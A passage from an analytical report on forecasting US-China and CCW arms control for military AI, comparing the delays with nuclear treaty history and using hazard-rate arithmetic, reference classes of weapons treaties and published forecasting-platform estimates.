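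Still, two of the AI steps concern how leaders may use a technology, and the superpowers had no comparable understanding about the bomb in the 1960s. This supports the view that promises about human control are easier to make than limits on equipment. AI diplomacy may therefore not follow the nuclear order of a hotline, then a test ban, then ceilings on weapons. The two countries could issue statements about human control for years without getting closer to limits on equipment.

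### When the AI clock started

How slow military AI diplomacy looks depends on when the talks began. The table takes three possible starting dates and adds to each the time from the Baruch Plan to the test ban (17.1 years) and to SALT I (25.9 years).

| Start of the AI clock | Years elapsed by December 2026 | As slow as the test ban | As slow as SALT I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCW members decide to discuss autonomous weapons, November 2013 | 13.1 | 2031 | 2039 |
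| Biden and Xi agree to an AI dialogue, November 2023 | 3.1 | 2041 | 2049 |
| First AI talks under the Trump-Xi agreement, September 2026 | 0.2 | 2043 | 2052 |

The choice of starting point also changes how the incident channel compares with the hotline, which came 17 years after the Baruch Plan. The channel took almost 13 years from the CCW decision but less than three from the meeting near San Francisco, and the shorter count would make AI diplomacy look remarkably quick.

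The 2013 date is a good match in that the CCW talks, like those of 1946, took place in a UN forum and were about weapons. But their subject is narrower, and Heyns, campaigners and governments without advanced autonomous weapons pressed for them, while the Baruch Plan came from the only country that had the bomb. The 2023 date involves the right two countries, but they were agreeing to discuss AI risks and were not considering a proposal to control a weapon.

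A strict comparison would count from the date when a leading military power offers to give up, or accept limits on, an AI weapon it has or could soon have, if its rivals do the same. The Baruch Plan was such an offer, although its terms were unacceptable to Moscow. Neither the United States nor China has made one for AI. By that measure, military AI diplomacy has not yet reached the stage nuclear diplomacy reached in June 1946. The 13 years of talks in Geneva would then have no counterpart in the nuclear record, because the first serious nuclear proposal came only ten months after Hiroshima.

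## Turning the delay into a probability

A forecaster can use simple arithmetic to turn the nuclear delay into a probability of a military AI agreement in the next few years. The result is less precise than it looks, because it depends mostly on assumptions that the nuclear record cannot settle. The calculations in this section are this report's own, except where it cites a source.

### What a single delay implies

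The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it stays constant and the average wait for an agreement is m years, the chance of an agreement within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m)

If the average wait for an agreement is 17 years, the time from the Baruch Plan to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the chance of one within five years is 1 − e^(−5/17), or about 25 per cent. If the average wait is 26 years, the time from the Baruch Plan to SALT I, the chance is about 17 per cent.

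If the hazard rate is constant, the probability of an agreement within the next five years is the same in 2026 as it was in 2013. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect a treaty around 2030 in particular, the date reached by adding 17 years to 2013. The nuclear hazard rate was probably not constant. It rose for SALT as the Soviet Union approached parity, and it fell for a ban on multiple warheads once flight tests had succeeded.

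The larger problem is that we can learn very little about the average from one case. If the true average were about 6 years, roughly one wait in twenty would last 17 years or longer. If it were 330 years, roughly one in twenty would end within 17 years. A single wait of 17 years is therefore compatible, at 90 per cent confidence, with any average between about 6 and 330 years.

| Average wait | Chance of agreement within five years | Chance of 13 years passing without one |
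| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 57% | 11% |
| 17 years | 25% | 47% |
| 26 years | 17% | 61% |
| 330 years | 1.5% | 96% |

The last column is there because the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone 13 years without a binding instrument. That is some evidence against a very short average wait, but it hardly helps to choose among the other three. SALT I does not solve this problem, because it is not an independent second observation. The same two governments negotiated it during the same rivalry, partly because the test ban had gone well enough.

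### Laplace's rule and the Geneva talks

A forecaster could also ignore nuclear weapons and use only the record of the AI talks. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened in any trial so far. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It initially assumes that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior.

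Under the rule, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). The Geneva talks have had 13 failures, so their chance of success in the coming year is 1 in 15. The chance of five more failures is 14/15 × 15/16 × 16/17 × 17/18 × 18/19, which simplifies to 14/19, or 74 per cent. The chance of a binding instrument within five years is therefore 26 per cent.

This is almost the same as the 25 per cent from the test ban, but the match is a coincidence. The uniform prior implies that in November 2013, before the first meeting, there was an even chance of a binding instrument within a year, which nobody involved believed. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low and very high chances, lowers the five-year figure to 15 per cent. With only thirteen years of data, the choice of prior still matters.

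The start date matters even more. If the count begins with the Biden-Xi meeting of November 2023, three years have passed without a binding agreement, and the rule gives a 56 per cent chance of one in the next five. If it begins with the first talks under the Trump-Xi agreement in September 2026, the chance rises to 83 per cent, simply because the newer talks have had no time to fail.

The rule would also have done badly on the nuclear case. Someone using it every five years from June 1946 to forecast a treaty like the test ban within the next five years would have given probabilities of 83, 45, 31 and 24 per cent. The treaty came in the last of these periods, when the forecast was lowest. The rule's forecast can only fall while nothing is signed, and a forecaster in June 1961 would have needed to know about fallout, China and Germany to do better.

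The years in Geneva are also not independent trials, because the same few governments refused each time for much the same reasons. The 13 years of refusal are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to thirteen. The chance of agreement also differs from year to year. The experts' new mandate runs to 2028, which makes a binding protocol in 2027 very unlikely, and the big decisions tend to come at review conferences every five years. There have been three of those since the subject came up, in 2016, 2021 and 2026, and three failures give a 20 per cent chance of success at the next one.

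The forum's general record gives a similar figure. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the forum has gone 30 years without producing a new law regulating weapons. That slightly understates its record, since members adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. That protocol and the ban on blinding lasers are the only two added to the convention in the 46 years since governments agreed on it. At that rate, the chance of a new protocol on any subject within five years is about 20 per cent.

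### Adding other weapons

Forecasters who have only one case usually look for others to build a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar. People remember the nuclear case partly because treaties eventually came, which is another reason to add other cases.

The historical appendix to CNAS's report on AI and arms control provides a wider set of cases, covering attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity onwards. Not all of them belong in a forecast about rival governments. The appendix calls Japan's abandonment of firearms, which lasted about 250 years, one of the most successful restrictions ever, but it required no negotiation with an enemy. A single government imposed it on its own country after winning a civil war, beginning in 1607 with an order that all gunsmiths move to one city.

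The number of past successes also depends on how a forecaster defines success. Pope Urban II banned the use of the crossbow against Christians in 1097 and Pope Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139, yet the weapon was in widespread use within a few decades. A forecaster who counts prohibitions would record two successes, while CNAS calls the ban a total failure because it counts an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states do.

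The table below covers more recent weapons. Each delay runs from when governments first formally discussed or proposed the restriction to when they signed or adopted a treaty. For chemical and biological weapons, the table uses the treaties that ban possession, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war.

| Weapon | Governments took it up | Treaty | Wait in years | Have the US, Russia and China all joined? |
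| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1972 | 4 | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 | 9 | Yes |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1974 | 1997 | 23 | No |
| Chemical weapons | 1968 | 1993 | 25 | Yes |
| Cluster munitions | 1974 | 2008 | 34 | No |
| Cyber weapons | 1998 | None | 28 so far | |
| Anti-satellite weapons | 1978 | None | 48 so far | |
| Flechettes (small steel darts) | 1974 | None | 52 so far | |

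These start dates are as arguable as the nuclear ones. The wait for a cluster weapons ban was 34 years if counted from 1974, when Sweden and several other countries proposed prohibiting anti-personnel cluster weapons, but less than two if counted from February 2007, when the conference that began the successful negotiations met in Oslo. The wait for a landmine ban was 23 years, or five if counted from the international campaign of 1992.

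### What happens when the failures are left out

The five treaties took an average of 19 years, which the hazard formula converts to a 23 per cent chance within five years. This is only weak support for the similar figure from the test ban, because the average includes only weapons that ended up with a treaty. Flechettes were in the same 1974 proposal as cluster weapons, and a forecaster that year could not have known that governments would eventually ban cluster weapons but not flechettes.

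If the hazard rate is constant, the correct way to include unfinished cases is to add up all the years of waiting and divide by the number of treaties. The five successes contribute 95 years and the three open cases another 128. Dividing the total of 223 by five gives an average wait of about 45 years. The chance of a treaty within five years is then 11 per cent, compared with 23 per cent when only the successes are counted.

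The probability falls further if an agreement counts only when the major powers have joined. By that definition, landmines and cluster munitions still have no agreement, which leaves three successes in a combined 270 years of waiting, or one every 90 years on average. The five-year chance is then 5 per cent. It rises back to about 9 per cent if the weaker 1980 rules on landmines, which all three countries have accepted, count as an agreement.

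Adding submarines, which Russia proposed banning in 1899, would contribute 127 years and lower the estimate for a treaty of any kind further, from 11 per cent to 7. With only eight or nine cases, a forecaster's choice of examples can determine the estimate. The cases are also not fully independent. CNAS argues that agreements build on earlier ones, and that the landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible.

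The class also leaves out every weapon that governments never discussed limiting. That is reasonable for autonomous weapons, because the talks have begun, but it would be misleading for a new military use of AI that no government has yet raised.

Anti-satellite weapons count as a failure in the table because there is no treaty on them, but CNAS lists the superpowers' restraint over them as a tacit success. That is generous, since both countries tested such weapons. Still, states sometimes hold back without signing anything, and CNAS finds that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states comply with it. A forecast about treaties is therefore only a rough guide to how militaries will behave.

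Adjusting the forecast for how useful the weapon is would be better than adding more cases. CNAS draws on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who separately studied why some weapons get restricted. Watts lists six criteria and Crootof eight, and CNAS reads both as making a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important. This fits the table, where the three treaties that all the major powers joined cover weapons their armies could mostly do without. Autonomous weapons look more useful than any of those, so the forecast for a binding limit should probably be below the average for the class.

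Frequent diplomacy is not a reliable sign that arms control will succeed, as the decades before the Second World War show. CNAS lists 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control. They signed agreements in at least six of those years, a far higher rate than the CCW's, but several of the agreements, including the rules on submarines and on bombing cities, failed in wartime.

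### Published forecasts

There seems to be no published probability for a binding CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, or for a treaty between the United States and China on military AI. The nearest forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions and scores them for accuracy. One question there, *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), written by the user crule, has a deadline of the start of 2031. In October 2025 its 48 forecasters put the chance of the United States signing by then at 5 per cent, down from 11 per cent in December 2024.

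Other questions concern AI in general.

| Wording | Date of forecast | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States to "sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems before 2031" | October 2025 | 5% |
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | June 2026 | 9% |
| US and China to "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
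| The same kind of treaty to "be signed by the US and China" | December 2024 | 35% by 2030, 58% by 2035, 70% by 2040 |
| "international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033" | March 2026 | 23% |

The 9 per cent forecast is also from Metaculus, and its 144 forecasters are the largest crowd among the forecasts whose crowd size is known. The last row is from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a thinly traded market that uses play money. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broadly human-level abilities. A moratorium would count only if it had serious enforcement, so voluntary guidelines would not qualify.

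The third and fourth rows cover similar outcomes but have different requirements. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be bound, whereas *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only signatures. A country can sign a treaty without being bound by it, and both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but neither has ratified it. The two forecasts are also seven months apart, and forecasts like these can shift quickly. By August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 16 per cent chance of both countries being party to a treaty by 2030, down from 19 in July. Only 22 people had answered, so a few new forecasters could have moved it several points.

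These probabilities are easier to compare with the nuclear case as average waits. Under a constant hazard rate, 9 per cent over the two and a half years from June 2026 implies an average wait of about 27 years, close to the delay before SALT I. The 5 per cent for an American signature on an autonomous weapons treaty implies about 100 years. The forecasters may well have used neither comparison, and they all wrote before the autumn of 2026, which brought the incident channel, the Shenzhen understanding and the new mandate in Geneva.

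Surveys of experts are less helpful. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses to a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, between April and June 2026. Respondents scored how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 29, and more than 80 per cent gave a score below 50. Respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China as what might lead to a binding multilateral agreement, but the survey had no question about how likely such a deal was. Of those who gave a location, 84 per cent lived in North America.

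The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. In one recent round, it asked them when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It does not appear to have published a forecast for a military AI treaty.

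### Whether forecasters are too pessimistic about diplomacy

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd concluded that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. His conclusion doesn't justify raising the treaty forecasts, because AI progress and treaties depend on different people. AI improved quickly because companies wanted it to and could pay for it, and they didn't need their rivals' permission. A treaty needs the consent of governments that may each prefer to wait. In the 1940s General Groves expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did, but a more accurate forecast of the bomb would not have helped anyone predict when the two countries would agree to limit nuclear weapons.

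Faster progress could raise or lower the chance of agreement. To find out whether forecasters are too pessimistic about diplomacy, we have to score their forecasts about it, and few of those can be scored yet. One part of the Metaculus question on signatures was about a treaty before 2025. The forecast in December 2024 was 1 per cent, and there was no treaty, but a forecast made with only weeks left is a very weak test.

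### Four questions that can be settled

"Will there be arms control for military AI?" combines events with very different probabilities. Separate questions are better, provided that the public will be able to see the answers. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) show why public visibility matters. They asked forecasters with excellent records whether the United States and China would build neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, into their nuclear command systems by 2028, with public confirmation by 2038. One forecaster gave China a 70 per cent chance of doing so and the United States 60 per cent, but put the chance that the public would find out at only 15 per cent for China and 35 per cent for the United States. Multiplying the two steps gives about 10 per cent for China and 21 per cent for the United States, so the forecaster's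 estimates make China more likely to take the step but less likely to be publicly confirmed as having taken it.

For the same reason, the questions below are about what governments publish, adopt or bring into force, not about whether officers actually review a machine's decisions.

| Step | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Hotline | By 31 December 2027, will both the American and Chinese governments have said publicly that their channel for AI incidents is operating? |
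| Political declaration | By 31 December 2028, will both have published matching commitments to human control over specified military decisions other than nuclear use? |
| Binding CCW protocol | By 31 December 2031, will the members of the CCW have adopted a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons? |
| Verified US-China limit | By 31 December 2035, will the two countries have brought into force a binding limit on a military AI system, or on the computing used to build one, with a stated way of checking compliance? |

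The hotline is the closest to completion. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, prints the two governments' September announcements side by side. Both say only that the countries agreed to establish a channel, so neither would settle the question yet. The governments also promise another round of the wider dialogue, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. A joint account of that round should raise the forecast a little. If the governments name the office that answers at each end or announce a test message, the forecast should rise a lot. Another unanswered call between the defence ministries, like the one in 2023, or a year without further details would be a reason to lower it.

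The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons would not settle the second question. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting would not settle it either, because China has not published the same commitment. The next evidence is due within days, when Trump and Xi meet in Miami. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster starts with a 20 per cent chance of a declaration by 2028, and expects China's report of the meeting to mention human control of military decisions in six out of ten cases where a declaration follows and one out of ten where it doesn't. If the report mentions it, the forecast should rise to 60 per cent. If it doesn't, the forecast should fall only to 10 per cent, since a short official report can leave out a lot.

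For the CCW protocol, the number of governments in favour is weak evidence as long as one objection can block the result. Going from 98 supporters to 110 should barely change the forecast, while a change in the US or Russian position should change it greatly. That change might come late. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to the ban on blinding lasers only six weeks before the conference adopted it, so a low forecast could be reasonable until almost the end. The clearest earlier sign would be a mandate to negotiate resulting from the experts' work in 2028. A treaty that supporters conclude outside the CCW would need its own forecast question, and so would membership, because the United States did not join the laser protocol until 2009, more than 13 years after its adoption.

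SALT I would have met the standard in the last question because it set numerical limits that each side could check by satellite, but the Biological Weapons Convention would not, because it has no effective verification. The most important evidence would be a public offer by either country to accept a limit if the other did the same. A joint trial of equipment that can confirm a training run's size without revealing anything else would also be important evidence, even if the first trials were unofficial.

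A serious accident is harder to interpret. More than 70 per cent of the people Brandt and Segal surveyed thought an accident would make AI governance more coherent. But a slight majority thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it, and an accident involving both armed forces could start such a conflict. The forecaster should wait to see whether the two governments respond by making a proposal or, as after the U-2 incident, by cancelling a meeting.
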